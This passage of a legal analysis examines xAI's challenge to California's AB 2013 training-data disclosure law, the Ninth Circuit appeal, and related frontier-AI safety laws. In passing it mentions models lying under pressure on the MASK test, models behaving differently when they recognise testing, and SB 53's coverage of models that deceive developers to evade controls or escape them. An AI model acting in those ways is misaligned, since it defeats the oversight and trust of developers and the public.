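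But xAI's description of California's interest is doubtful. The judge wrote that curiosity *alone* is *generally* insufficient, but he did not say that California had relied only on curiosity. Elsewhere in the order, as PPC Land reports, he credited the legislature with wanting to help people make informed decisions, and his medical example gives a practical reason for wanting the information.

California argues on appeal that the law advances "an important governmental interest" in providing transparency to the public, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. Stated that broadly, the interest sounds a lot like transparency for its own sake. The state also argues that the summaries give consumers facts for choosing between models, which is safer because it identifies a use for the information. *Sanchez* helps the state too, because the panel accepted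 as substantial an interest in reducing information asymmetries between companies and investors, who know less about the companies' emissions. AI developers have a similar information advantage over the people who use their models.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology and its allies offer more specific purposes. They say parents care whether a chatbot's training data included child sexual abuse material, financial advisers need tools transparent enough to satisfy their duties to clients, and companies in regulated industries want to avoid products that could expose them to liability. These purposes go beyond idle curiosity, but under *Edenfield* an outside group can't supply an interest that the state has not claimed. The examples help most where they match purposes in the legislative record, such as privacy, or illustrate the interest in consumer choice that California is defending.

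### One topic, from interest to burden

The third topic on AB 2013's list is the number of data points in the datasets. This looks like the easiest kind of disclosure to defend, because it is a plain fact and developers may give it in general ranges.

California first needs a substantial interest. Mere curiosity about how much text went into Grok would not be enough under the *Amestoy* majority's reasoning. A better reason for requiring disclosure is that the amount of data can affect reliability. A clinic comparing two systems that read X-rays would reasonably want to know if one developer used a few hundred images and the other several hundred thousand. xAI itself said in its motion that the size of its datasets helps make its models competitive, which implies that size is related to quality.

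The disclosure must then directly advance that interest. For the X-ray systems it probably does, because even a wide range would separate hundreds of images from hundreds of thousands. The benefit is less obvious for general chatbots, because developers train them on enormous amounts of text and the ranges for rival products might overlap. The law also doesn't define "data point". Suppose two developers use the same million web pages, with about 1,000 words on each. One counts pages and reports a million data points, while the other counts words and reports a billion. A buyer might think the second model learned from a thousand times as much material. Developers must also describe the types of data points, which should reveal what each one counted, but a buyer would have to read that description alongside the count.

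xAI's challenge is as applied, so the usefulness of the figure for Grok matters more than its usefulness for X-ray software. The company's declaration says that ordinary people can't judge a model by the size of its datasets. California could reply that business customers also choose between chatbots, and that size is informative alongside the sources and types of data, even if it means little alone.

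California's argument on fit is stronger because the law lets companies report ranges. A range takes less work to prepare than an exact count and reveals less to competitors. MLex reports that California told the trial court that the law does not require companies to disclose trade secrets, and a wide range is easier to square with that position than an exact figure. Under *Fox*, the state need not prove that it chose the least restrictive version of the law. But a wider range also gives buyers less information, which makes it harder for California to show that the disclosure is useful.

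Suppose the judge has only xAI's declaration and California's appeal to common sense, and finds them evenly balanced. If xAI bears the burden, it has not shown that it will probably win, and it must keep publishing its dataset size. If California bears the burden, xAI is likely to succeed on this topic and could seek an injunction limited to dataset size, while the other eleven topics stayed in force.

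## Do training-data summaries help consumers, and what do they cost developers?

When Judge Bernal left open how useful the summaries are, AB 2013 had been in force for two months and several developers had already posted theirs. The summaries from xAI and OpenAI are too general to be much use to buyers or rivals. This is a problem for both California's claim that the summaries inform people and xAI's claim that they give away secrets.

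### What developers posted

xAI posted its disclosure on 30 December 2025 at the back of its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), a policy on risks such as biological weapons, where few shoppers would look for it. It has fewer than 400 words, and one sentence appears twice. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is shorter, at about 260 words, and covers all the company's systems at once. xAI had complained that it couldn't tell whether California wanted 100 words or 100 pages. Both companies settled near the lower figure.

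The table compares their answers on four of the twelve topics. (A token is a small unit of data, such as a word or part of a word, that a model handles as a number.)

| Topic | xAI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of data points | Trillions to tens of trillions of tokens | Trillions of tokens of text, images, audio and audiovisual material |
| Copyright and similar rights | Some data are in the public domain; xAI has the "necessary rights" to use its datasets | Some data may be under copyright; some are in the public domain |
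| Personal information | The datasets "may incidentally include" it | The datasets may include it, though OpenAI tries to reduce the amount |
| Date of first use | A month for each of eight models, from August 2023 (Grok 1) to May 2025 (Grok 4.1) | 2021, for all systems |

The answers on size are too broad for readers to compare the two companies, because xAI's range and OpenAI's "trillions" could each describe a collection of two trillion tokens or one of fifty trillion.

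The law requires developers to disclose whether their datasets include material protected by copyright, but xAI doesn't mention copyright. It claims to have the necessary rights, which is a legal conclusion that an author or publisher might dispute. OpenAI addresses copyright more directly. It is less clear about payment, mentioning partnerships with third parties, while xAI confirms that it bought or licensed some datasets.

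Both companies say their training data "may" include personal information, although the law requires them to say whether it does. OpenAI also says that people can stop it from training on their content and can ask it to remove certain personal information from ChatGPT's responses. That is probably the most useful information in either document for an ordinary user, but AB 2013 doesn't require developers to provide it.

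xAI does better on dates. Its list shows that Grok 3, Grok 4 and two "Fast" models all began training around September 2024, so a careful reader might guess that they share much of their data.

The topic of how datasets serve a system's purpose seemed the most likely to force developers to state opinions. In practice, they have answered it with mission statements. xAI wants models that are "maximally truth-seeking", and OpenAI wants to enhance creativity and advance science. Inflection AI, a smaller developer, writes in its *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) that its data help to unite emotional intelligence with ordinary intelligence. None of these answers connects a particular dataset to a particular ability. Inflection AI is more informative about sources, because it discloses using "synthetic distilled data", which usually means the output of another model.

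Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, posted a more structured document than OpenAI did, according to the law firm Goodwin's note *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026). The encyclopaedia article *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)* reports Anthropic's explanation that personal information enters its data incidentally when it collects public web pages. The article also reports that several other major developers had published nothing by early 2026.

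PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the filings from OpenAI and Anthropic as broad and lacking detail about particular datasets. Other developers' filings may well be brief too. Goodwin thinks many developers were waiting to see what the largest companies did and will probably copy them.

### xAI's longer summary for Europe

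The European Union also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish training summaries, and it provides a form for them. xAI completed one in July 2026 for a newer model. Its five-page *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) is considerably more informative than the California disclosure.

The company ticked the highest size band for each kind of data: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. It disclosed that the text includes social media posts, legal documents and source code, and that it has licensed text and images from rights holders. It said its crawler, a program that collects web pages, gathered data for the model from January 2024 to June 2026. It also said it uses keyword rules and automated classifiers to try to keep out illegal content.

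In the form's space for large public datasets, xAI named none and wrote that its main source was public material from the internet. When asked for the most relevant website domains, it gave categories such as "community sites". Maynard, a blogger who compared 11 of these European summaries, says they create a record of source categories that people can compare. But he found the size bands too broad to show how much data xAI used relative to other companies, and he notes that nobody has audited the figures.

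OpenAI also tells Europeans more about individual models. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers that model and its later releases. The company's California summary treats everything it has made since 2021 as one product, so it doesn't help someone choose between two OpenAI models.

The European summary is awkward for xAI because it discloses the sizes and kinds of its data sources, details the company calls trade secrets in California. xAI can fairly answer that a rival learns very little from a size range with no upper limit. But AB 2013 also lets developers use general ranges. Judge Bernal could not have considered this comparison because xAI published the European summary four months after his order.

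### What buyers could do with the information

In July 2026, AI researchers joined the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) and the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence in filing a brief for California. They argue that training data can contain problems that testing the finished model cannot reliably detect. As MLex quotes the brief, these include personal information, illegal material, "representational bias" and "benchmark contamination".

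Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the questions and answers from a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. The model may then score well because it memorized the answers. So a buyer who follows xAI's advice to rely on performance results instead of disclosure still has a reason to ask about the training data.

A summary helps readers judge whether a test's questions were in the training data only if its dates are precise. If a developer stopped collecting data in June and an independent group wrote a new test in August, the questions can't have been in the data, so the score deserves more trust. In its European summary, xAI gives June 2026 as the cutoff for Grok 4.5's data but adds that it keeps refining the model on newer material. In California, it says only that it has collected data at various times since March 2023 and is still collecting, so almost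 any test could be in the data.

The argument about illegal material has a similar weakness. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology cite in their brief a 2023 Stanford study that found child sexual abuse material in several prominent training datasets. In Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, supporters of the law write that the public knows about one dataset's problems only because outside researchers could look inside it. That is a better argument for opening datasets to researchers than for summarising them. A summary that named the datasets would still help a parent, who could then look up what researchers had found in each, but neither xAI nor OpenAI names any.

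CAIDP also argues, in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page it published before the briefs were due, that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against people using AI to make biological or chemical weapons, and that without disclosure, outsiders can't tell whether a developer has done so. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose any data cleaning and its purpose. But OpenAI wrote that it processes data to improve performance and accuracy, and xAI wrote that it does so to facilitate training. Neither answer shows whether the company removed dangerous material.

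Professional buyers have the clearest need. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology quote a law firm's warning that investment advisers could face compliance problems if a model was trained on confidential market information. They also mention healthcare companies with duties under privacy law and businesses that fear copyright claims. These buyers could use a good summary, but many of them can also negotiate and question the developer before signing a contract. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI already promise to cover some customers' copyright liability, which protects the customer without revealing anything about the data. A person choosing a chatbot for home use has no such bargaining power, but is also less likely to understand the developer's answers.

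Artists and writers may care most about these summaries. Popular AI uses the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on one of her drawings. A summary might give her a source and a collection period to investigate, but probably not a list of works she could search.

### Research on the information gap

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology cite two pieces of research to show that buyers know too little. One is the December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which Wan and colleagues at Stanford assess how open developers are about their models. They found the "upstream" area, which includes training data and computing power, to be "the least transparent yet most heterogeneous". This means that developers reveal less about it than about other areas, and the amount they reveal varies more between developers.

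The index appeared just before AB 2013's deadline, so it gives a baseline but can't show what the law achieved. A later edition could show whether developers had become more open about data, but it would still measure only what they publish, not whether anyone uses it.

The other is a 2026 paper by Erlei and colleagues on whether AI could become a "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good products from bad, so they won't pay extra for quality and good sellers leave. Erlei and colleagues write that large information gaps remain despite efforts to regulate disclosure. But the paper's title refers to information about the *capabilities* of AI systems, which is closer to a test score than to a list of data sources. The brief cites both works as evidence that the gap exists, but it is harder to show that a page about training data narrows it.

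Either side could gather better evidence before trial. An expert could give one group of buyers the posted summaries, a second group test results, and a third group both, then ask each group to choose a model for a specified job. If the third group chose no better than the second, xAI's argument would look strong. The experiment should include professional buyers as well as ordinary users, and it should use real summaries, because ideal ones would make the law look more useful than it is.

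### Are model cards enough?

xAI told the trial court that the end product is consumers' best measure of a model and the only one most of them care about. For someone who wants help planning a holiday, that is probably right. The company's model cards report, for example, how a model behaves when a user asks it to give a wrong answer. Nobody could work that out from a description of the training data.

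Test results also have limits, and xAI acknowledges some of them in the document that contains its AB 2013 disclosure. In that document, xAI commits to keeping its model's dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. It also writes that sound, realistic tests are difficult to construct, and that a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Those are good reasons to want evidence besides scores, but they don't show that a 300-word summary provides it.

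The brief by Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology argues against xAI that developers already track and publish the kind of information AB 2013 requires in their model cards, so the law adds little work. This helps California show that the burden is small, but it slightly weakens the case that the summaries help consumers, because a buyer gains less from a summary of facts that are already public.

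### What xAI says disclosure would cost

xAI supported its motion with declarations from two witnesses, Stanley and Barrett. As the company's motion presents their evidence, rivals who learned xAI's sources would immediately go and acquire the ones they lacked. The size of its datasets would help them work out what they were missing. Its cleaning methods would show them which data xAI thinks most improve a model.

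The motion illustrates the first of these with legal data. Many developers might collect court decisions from the courts' own websites. One developer might also use a less obvious source, such as the legal website Justia, or assemble a private collection of briefs on common questions. Its model might then answer legal questions better. A competitor who learned about the data could copy the idea without doing the search itself.

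This harm is believable if a developer has to name its sources, but much less so if it can write "publicly available Internet data", as xAI did. According to Popular AI, xAI argued in its September 2026 reply on appeal that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. A partial list of names could do that, since a competitor could contact any supplier on it. But the broad categories xAI has already published can hardly have that effect, because xAI told the court that its disclosure "does not reveal its trade secrets".

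xAI also pointed to the work involved. If the law requires as much detail as the company fears, its staff would have to find and catalogue information about every dataset behind every model, and the cost would rise with the age of the model. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology reply that xAI called the burden "economically devastating" in its complaint without alleging what the burden actually is. They also point to the company's $250 billion valuation. Wealth would be a poor answer for a small developer, whom the law also covers, but xAI's speech and property claims concern only the law's application to xAI.

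The behaviour of xAI's competitors suggests that a short summary burdens developers little. As LawAI points out, OpenAI and Anthropic posted disclosures and did not sue, although they presumably have secrets worth protecting too. Anthropic may also have spent little time on its document. Model Republic, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, reports that a detection program rated the text as entirely AI-written and that the file's title still contained the word "DRAFT". Detectors make mistakes, so this is weak evidence.

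### The secret that xAI did not identify

Under California law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has tried to keep secret. To show its efforts at secrecy, xAI said that its employees sign confidentiality agreements, that their access to datasets expires, and that the company simulates security breaches to test its defences.

xAI had more trouble showing what its trade secret was. PPC Land reports that Judge Bernal found no allegation that xAI uses unique datasets, that its datasets are meaningfully larger or smaller than its competitors', or that it cleans them in a distinctive way. In its complaint, xAI instead described AI companies in general and acknowledged that many of them use overlapping data. The Ninth Circuit requires a company to describe a trade secret specifically enough to distinguish it from general knowledge in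 the field, and xAI had not done so.

In the passages that Chambers quotes, the judge accepted that datasets and details about them could "hypothetically" qualify as trade secrets, but held that xAI was unlikely to win its property claim "based on the Complaint as pled". The company's February reply didn't solve the problem, at least in the part quoted in MLex's *xAI files reply, asks court to enjoin California AI data disclosure law* (2026). There xAI claimed secrecy for the "unique make-up of its datasets" without explaining how they are unique.

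xAI might object that it can't describe a secret in a public lawsuit without losing it. But courts let parties file confidential evidence under seal, and xAI's motion itself cites an order protecting OpenAI's training data in a copyright case. The company could use the same kind of protection to show the judge a list of its sources and explain which ones its rivals lack.

The judge's finding also weakens the argument that AB 2013 places an undue burden on speech. The most serious harm xAI describes is the loss of its secrets. If it can't identify a secret that a high-level summary would expose, that harm is hypothetical, and the remaining burden is mostly the effort of writing the summary. xAI published one the day after it sued. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology add that the relevant burden is one that discourages a company from speaking, and xAI can still say whatever else it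 likes about its models.

The property ruling doesn't settle the speech question. To win its property claim, xAI has to prove that it owns a secret. Under the First Amendment, it can object to publishing even a fact that isn't secret, and California has to justify requiring the disclosure. xAI hasn't proved that the law burdens it heavily, but the gaps in its complaint don't prove that the burden is light.

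The law's benefit to consumers and burden on developers depend largely on whether California accepts what xAI has already posted. If the Attorney General decided that "publicly available Internet data" was too vague and demanded the names of websites and suppliers, buyers would get a more useful summary, because they could look up what researchers had found in those sources. xAI could also describe a specific loss, showing the judge what each source had cost and which competitors didn't have it.

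## What is the appeal about, and what could the Supreme Court change?

xAI's appeal, No. 26-1591 in the Ninth Circuit, concerns only the refusal of a preliminary injunction. A party that loses a ruling in federal court must usually wait for a final judgment before appealing, but Congress made an exception for orders that grant or refuse injunctions. The appeals judges therefore don't have to decide whether AB 2013 is valid. They have to decide whether Judge Bernal was wrong to refuse relief because xAI had not shown that it would probably win.

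Appeals courts give trial judges some leeway over preliminary injunctions and reverse only for an "abuse of discretion". A legal error counts as an abuse, though, and appeals judges examine legal questions afresh. Most of the important issues in this order are legal: whether the summaries are commercial speech, which test applies and who carries the burden of proof. The panel can also affirm for a reason the judge didn't adopt, so California can still win under Zauderer even though he applied Central Hudson.

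xAI filed its opening brief on 14 May 2026, California responded on 15 July, and xAI replied on 4 September, according to the filings that Popular AI links to. The trial court has paused its own proceedings in the meantime. That is awkward, because Judge Bernal denied the injunction partly for lack of information, and the pause delays the stage at which the parties would gather more.

AB 2013 has stayed in force, so developers must still publish their summaries. The Ninth Circuit can suspend a law during an appeal, as it did in November 2025 for one of two California climate-disclosure laws, according to the law firm King & Spalding in *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument on California's SB 253 and SB 261* (2026).

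### The argument of 18 November

Judge Johnnie Rawlinson, one of the three judges who heard the case, asked whether it was reasonable for citizens to know what goes into AI models. Another panel member, Judge Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI, which cites Reuters' coverage.

A "yes" to Judge Rawlinson's question would help California most under Zauderer. It would not be enough under Central Hudson, because a state can reasonably want to inform people and still require too much disclosure.

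Judge Forrest's question is harder for California. The Ninth Circuit had the same worry in *X Corp.*, the case about social-media reports. In a passage quoted on The Volokh Conspiracy, the court called one broad rule untenable because "basically any compelled disclosure by any business about its activities would be commercial". *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which xAI filed in the Supreme Court case about Oregon's drug-price law, gives examples of what a state might ask for next. It says consumers would like to know how many hours junior bankers at Goldman Sachs work, whether a carmaker thinks a rival's SUV is better than its own, and how Hermès decides who may buy a Birkin bag.

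*Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit's decision on that Oregon law, already answers two of these. People argue about bankers' hours whether or not they are clients, so that information has meaning apart from any sale. The carmaker would be giving an opinion. The handbag is harder because Hermès's selection policy is about a product, has no obvious political meaning and would interest shoppers, so a court might well call it commercial speech. The state should then fail at the next stage of the analysis, where it has to name an interest beyond curiosity.

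California can offer a limit, but much of it depends on whether judges scrutinize the state's interest rather than accept "transparency" as an answer. Judge Forrest's question also applies, on a smaller scale, to the statute's open-ended list of topics. California's lawyers answer that the law requires only high-level descriptions.

Questions at oral argument are weak evidence of how judges will vote, because judges often press the side they expect to support. The panel has no deadline for a decision. Another panel heard argument on the climate laws on 9 January 2026 and ruled ten months later, on 9 November.

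### What the panel could do

**The panel could affirm under Zauderer.** The privacy group S.T.O.P.'s case page, *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), records that 28 scholars and civil-society groups joined the Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology brief, which seeks this result. The panel would keep Judge Bernal's finding that the summaries are probably commercial speech, but apply Zauderer instead of Central Hudson. That would remove most of the "distinct possibility" of winning that he saw for xAI under Central Hudson. xAI could still contest particular topics in the trial court.

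The panel could **affirm under *Central Hudson*** in two ways. It could find that common sense and the legislative record probably make California's justification sufficient already. That would favour the state more than the order does, because it would answer the questions about usefulness and breadth that the judge left open. Or it could agree that xAI had not shown enough, which would leave the order as it stands. This second route is hard to reconcile with *Thalheimer* and *Doe*, which bind the panel and put the burden on the government before trial.

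The panel might accept the judge's reasoning up to and including his choice of the Central Hudson test, but hold that he put the burden on the wrong side and send the case back. xAI wants an injunction, but its argument that he relied on speculation also supports this more modest remedy. The judge would then decide whether California had shown that the law probably passes the test. If it had not, he would have to consider the other requirements for an injunction, which he skipped in March, including irreparable injury and the public interest. California could ask to file evidence about consumers, which it has not yet done, so xAI's success might be brief.

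The Ninth Circuit could **reverse**, as it did in *X Corp.* on 4 September 2024, when it overturned a refusal to block parts of AB 587 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2024). That ruling was also only preliminary, but it largely ended the dispute, because California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce those provisions.

The panel could reverse for xAI on either of two grounds. It could hold that the summaries are not commercial speech, in which case strict scrutiny would apply and the rest of Judge Bernal's analysis would no longer matter. To do that, it would first have to explain why *Stolfi*, which binds it, doesn't control the case. Or it could hold that the summaries are commercial speech but that California failed to justify the law. That would overturn Judge Bernal's conclusion but leave in place his classification of the speech and the test he applied.

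An injunction should protect only xAI, because the company challenges the law as applied to itself. OpenAI would still have to publish its disclosures, though it could cite the decision if it sued. The panel could also block the disclosure requirements for one or two topics and leave the others in place.

xAI has appealed on vagueness and property as well, so it could win without any ruling on speech. And a decision on the speech claim might settle less than it appears to. In *Ranchers Cattlemen Action Legal Fund v. USDA* (2007), the Ninth Circuit said that its conclusions about a preliminary injunction generally don't bind the trial judge later in the case, except on pure questions of law. A holding that Zauderer covers AB 2013 would bind Judge Bernal. A prediction that California will probably prove the summaries useful would not.

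### The petition against *Stolfi*

The Supreme Court could change the law that all of these outcomes depend on. PhRMA, the drug industry association, has asked it to review *Stolfi* in *PhRMA v. O'Day*, No. 25-1018. The case has a new name because Sean O'Day now directs the Oregon agency that Andrew Stolfi used to run. PhRMA filed its petition on 20 February 2026, twelve days before Judge Bernal relied on *Stolfi*.

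SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* (2026) sets out the two questions that PhRMA wants answered:

- whether a government reporting requirement gets intermediate scrutiny, and passes it, "so long as it aims to correct 'information asymmetries' that are 'product-specific'";
- whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can never have a reasonable expectation, for the purposes of a property claim, that their trade secrets will stay secret.

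PhRMA's wording makes the Ninth Circuit's rule on speech sound broader than it was. Judge Koh's opinion also relied on the fact that a drug's costs mean little apart from its sale, and on Oregon's interest in fairer bargaining.

The justices have shown some interest. Oregon at first waived its right to respond (*Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, Petitioner v. Sean O'Day*, official Supreme Court docket, 2026), but on 30 March the Court asked for a response, which it normally does before taking a case. Oregon filed one on 28 May. The next day, PhRMA's lawyer told the Court's clerk that PhRMA was waiving the usual fourteen-day wait (Kedem, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day*, 2026).

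On 22 June the Court asked the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before it, whether it should hear the case. Morgan (2026), in *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge*, writes that the Court makes about a dozen such requests a term, out of thousands of petitions, and quotes an estimate that it eventually grants 70 to 75 percent of the petitions on which it makes one. Morgan's organisation, the Washington Legal Foundation, wants the Court to take the case, and the estimate looks too high. David Thompson and Melanie Wachtell, in *An Empirical Analysis of Supreme Court Certiorari Petition Procedures* (2009), found a rate of about a third for an earlier period, which is still far better than an ordinary petition's chances. The Court usually follows the Solicitor General's advice.

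xAI filed its brief supporting PhRMA on 26 March, three weeks after losing before Judge Bernal. Its best argument is that the Ninth Circuit's version of intermediate scrutiny is circular. If a state's interest is in giving consumers information, then forcing companies to give consumers information will always advance it, and the test can't fail. Oregon has a decent reply in its bargaining interest, but California's interest in helping people choose a chatbot is closer to what xAI describes. The Supreme Court could therefore side with Oregon and still leave AB 2013 exposed.

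### Which parts of the order depend on *Stolfi*

Judge Bernal started from the premise that a law compelling a company to address the public is content-based. That premise would survive because, although it appears in *Stolfi*, it comes from older Supreme Court cases such as *Riley* and *NIFLA*. PhRMA and xAI also both favor it.

His finding that the summaries are commercial speech is the most vulnerable. xAI told the justices that he "felt bound" by *Stolfi* on this point, which fits how he quoted that decision in his order. If the Supreme Court held that speech is commercial only when it proposes a transaction, the summaries would no longer qualify, and California would probably face strict scrutiny. The Court could also reverse on narrower grounds by agreeing with Judge Bea, who dissented in *Stolfi*, that a state can make a company disclose facts such as its prices but not its reasons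 for them. Most of AB 2013's twelve topics would probably survive that rule, but the two about purpose would be at risk.

Judge Bernal's choice of Central Hudson depends less directly on *Stolfi*, since he cited *Milavetz* for it. xAI calls applying that test to compelled disclosures a category error. It argues that intermediate scrutiny is for restrictions on commercial speech, and that a company that has said nothing has no commercial speech for the state to regulate. If the Court agreed, compelled disclosures would get either Zauderer or strict scrutiny. xAI assumes the law would then get strict scrutiny, because it also wants Zauderer confined mainly to misleading advertising. If the Court accepted the first argument but rejected the second, California could face an easier test than the one Judge Bernal applied.

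xAI's brief misdescribes the order on the final step, which concerns whether the law works and how far it reaches. Its lawyers wrote that Judge Bernal thought a consumer's theoretical use for the information was "enough for California to clear intermediate scrutiny", but he held only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win.

*Stolfi* matters to this step mainly because it let Oregon rely on common sense instead of data. Without *Stolfi*, California would need evidence that the summaries help people choose, and the summaries xAI and OpenAI have posted are unlikely to provide it.

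A ruling on the property question would change less. Judge Bernal rejected xAI's property claim because the company had not identified a trade secret. He did not rely on California's other argument, that AI is a highly regulated industry. According to xAI, the state wrote in February that although "generative AI is novel", the company should have expected more regulatory scrutiny. A win for PhRMA on this question would weaken that argument but would not revive xAI's claim as pleaded.

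None of this would produce an injunction automatically, because the lower courts would first have to apply the new rule to AB 2013. If the Supreme Court refuses to hear *O'Day*, *Stolfi* remains binding in the Ninth Circuit, though a refusal would not be a ruling on whether the decision was right.

The Supreme Court can usually hear and decide a case by the summer if it accepts the case by about mid-January. A case accepted later normally waits for the term that starts in October. The Ninth Circuit panel may rule on xAI's appeal under *Stolfi* before the justices act, or hold the appeal until they have. If the panel rules for California first, xAI can petition the Supreme Court and ask the justices to hold its petition until they have dealt with Oregon's law.

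## Would the same reasoning protect other disclosure laws?

Judge Bernal's order binds no other court, and even another judge in the same federal district may reason differently about the next law. Seven months earlier, Judge Otis Wright of that district ruled on two California climate disclosure laws. He applied the lenient Zauderer test to one without requiring any link to misleading advertising. A Ninth Circuit decision in xAI's appeal would bind federal trial courts in California and eight other western states, but not those in New York, Illinois or Colorado.

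Other judges can still borrow the order's reasoning if it persuades them. It would apply almost unchanged to the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, the bill would have the Federal Trade Commission require developers to disclose where their training data come from, how they train their models and whether they collect data from users. These are mostly facts about a product, and someone choosing a chatbot might well care whether the company keeps their conversations. The reasoning is harder to apply to state laws on the safety of the most capable models.

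### Incidents, frameworks and predictions

Three states have passed such laws: California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect in January 2027. All three apply to developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models and place the heaviest duties on the largest companies. They require developers to state plain facts, describe their practices, and make some statements that are closer to opinions.

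California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. New York will allow 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The incidents covered by SB 53 include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to someone's death or injury. Whether that happened is a question of fact. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which takes more judgement to identify.

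The incident reports are the most factual part of SB 53 but fit Judge Bernal's reasoning worst. He classed AB 2013's summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose a model, but customers can't use the incident reports that way because SB 53 keeps them confidential. California would do better to rely on Judge Koh's suggestion in *Stolfi*, the Oregon drug-price case, that a requirement to report to a government agency should face strict scrutiny only if it compels a political or ideological statement. She didn't adopt that rule, so another court would have to. Even under strict scrutiny, California would have a good case, since it can't respond to an accident that only the developer knows about.

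**Frameworks.** SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests for dangerous abilities, protects its weights and reduces the risks it finds. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the Ninth Circuit, when it blocked California's law on social-media reports (AB 587), suggested that a state could make platforms disclose their existing moderation policies. A safety framework is also a policy, but a large developer must have one, while a platform with no policy on hate speech could say so. Much of SB 53 therefore regulates how a company manages danger, which the published framework then describes.

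A framework is less clearly commercial speech. A bank choosing a model might read one, but how a developer keeps its model from helping someone make a biological weapon matters just as much to people who will never buy anything from the developer. The court in *Stolfi* treated Oregon's reports as commercial partly because a drug's costs mean little apart from its sale.

**Predictions.** SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment when they release a new frontier model in California. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For example, the model might give expert help with a weapon or escape its developer's control.

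Such an assessment is part fact and part judgement. xAI, for example, sets a limit of 50% for dishonesty on the MASK test. A score of 40% would be a fact, but two people who accept that score could disagree about whether anything under 50% is safe enough.

A risk assessment may look more like the reports in the AB 587 case than like a list of data sources, because the state chooses the category, here "catastrophic risk", and the company has to assess its own product against it. The answer can also commit the company to a position in a public argument, since people disagree strongly about whether AI could escape human control. Disclosing that it collected public web pages doesn't commit a developer to a position in that way.

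In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a similar California requirement that online services report on the risks their products posed to children. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that the court refused to treat those reports as commercial speech because businesses had to "opine on and mitigate" children's exposure to harmful content. California could answer that the children's law made companies judge other people's speech, whereas testers can check whether a model gives a beginner usable instructions for making nerve gas. That answer is good for weapons but weaker for loss of control, because no test can establish how likely a disaster is.

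Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois will require large developers to get annual independent audits from 2028. California's law has no such requirement. Because an audit gives the auditor's opinion, there is less worry about forcing a company to profess a belief. A developer required to publish the findings could still object to carrying someone else's message, as the clinics did in *NIFLA*.

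### The climate laws before Judge Wright

The litigation over California's climate laws is the best evidence of how courts might treat these differences. SB 253 covers greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report every two years on the financial risks they face from climate change and how they are addressing them. Business groups sued in *Chamber of Commerce v. California Air Resources Board*, and Judge Wright of the US District Court for the Central District of California refused a preliminary injunction in *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

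He found that both laws regulated commercial speech, partly because companies already published similar information to attract customers and investors. For example, more than 400 S&P 500 companies had set targets for reducing emissions. A state defending a frontier-AI law could make the same argument, since several leading developers published safety frameworks before any law required them.

Judge Wright then applied different tests to the two laws. Emissions figures qualified for Zauderer because companies calculate them by recognised methods and don't have to accept blame for them. He applied the Central Hudson test to the risk reports because he considered them "subjective and predictive opinion". California argued that a company that didn't evaluate its climate risks could say so. He replied that this didn't turn other companies' predictions into facts.

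He also examined the evidence more closely than Judge Bernal did. He quoted the rule that shifts the burden to the government and held California to it. The state argued that emissions reports would help consumers, but its evidence concerned carbon labels on individual products and included studies of shoppers in Germany and China. SB 253 requires companies to report company-wide emissions, and a company with large total emissions may still make a low-carbon product. He therefore rejected the consumer argument and relied on the state's interests in informing investors and reducing emissions.

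AB 2013 is stronger on this point because it requires information about AI systems rather than about the companies that make them. But OpenAI published one summary for all its systems, which has much the same defect as a company-wide emissions total. If California accepts summaries like that, it will be harder for the state to argue that they help people choose between products.

The business groups had challenged both laws as a whole, which is harder because they had to show that the laws' unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed the constitutional ones. Judge Wright wrote that a company with no California investors might have won if it had challenged SB 253 only as applied to itself. xAI has brought that narrower challenge, so California can't defend AB 2013 against it merely by pointing to other developers whose customers find the summaries useful.

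### What the Ninth Circuit did to SB 261

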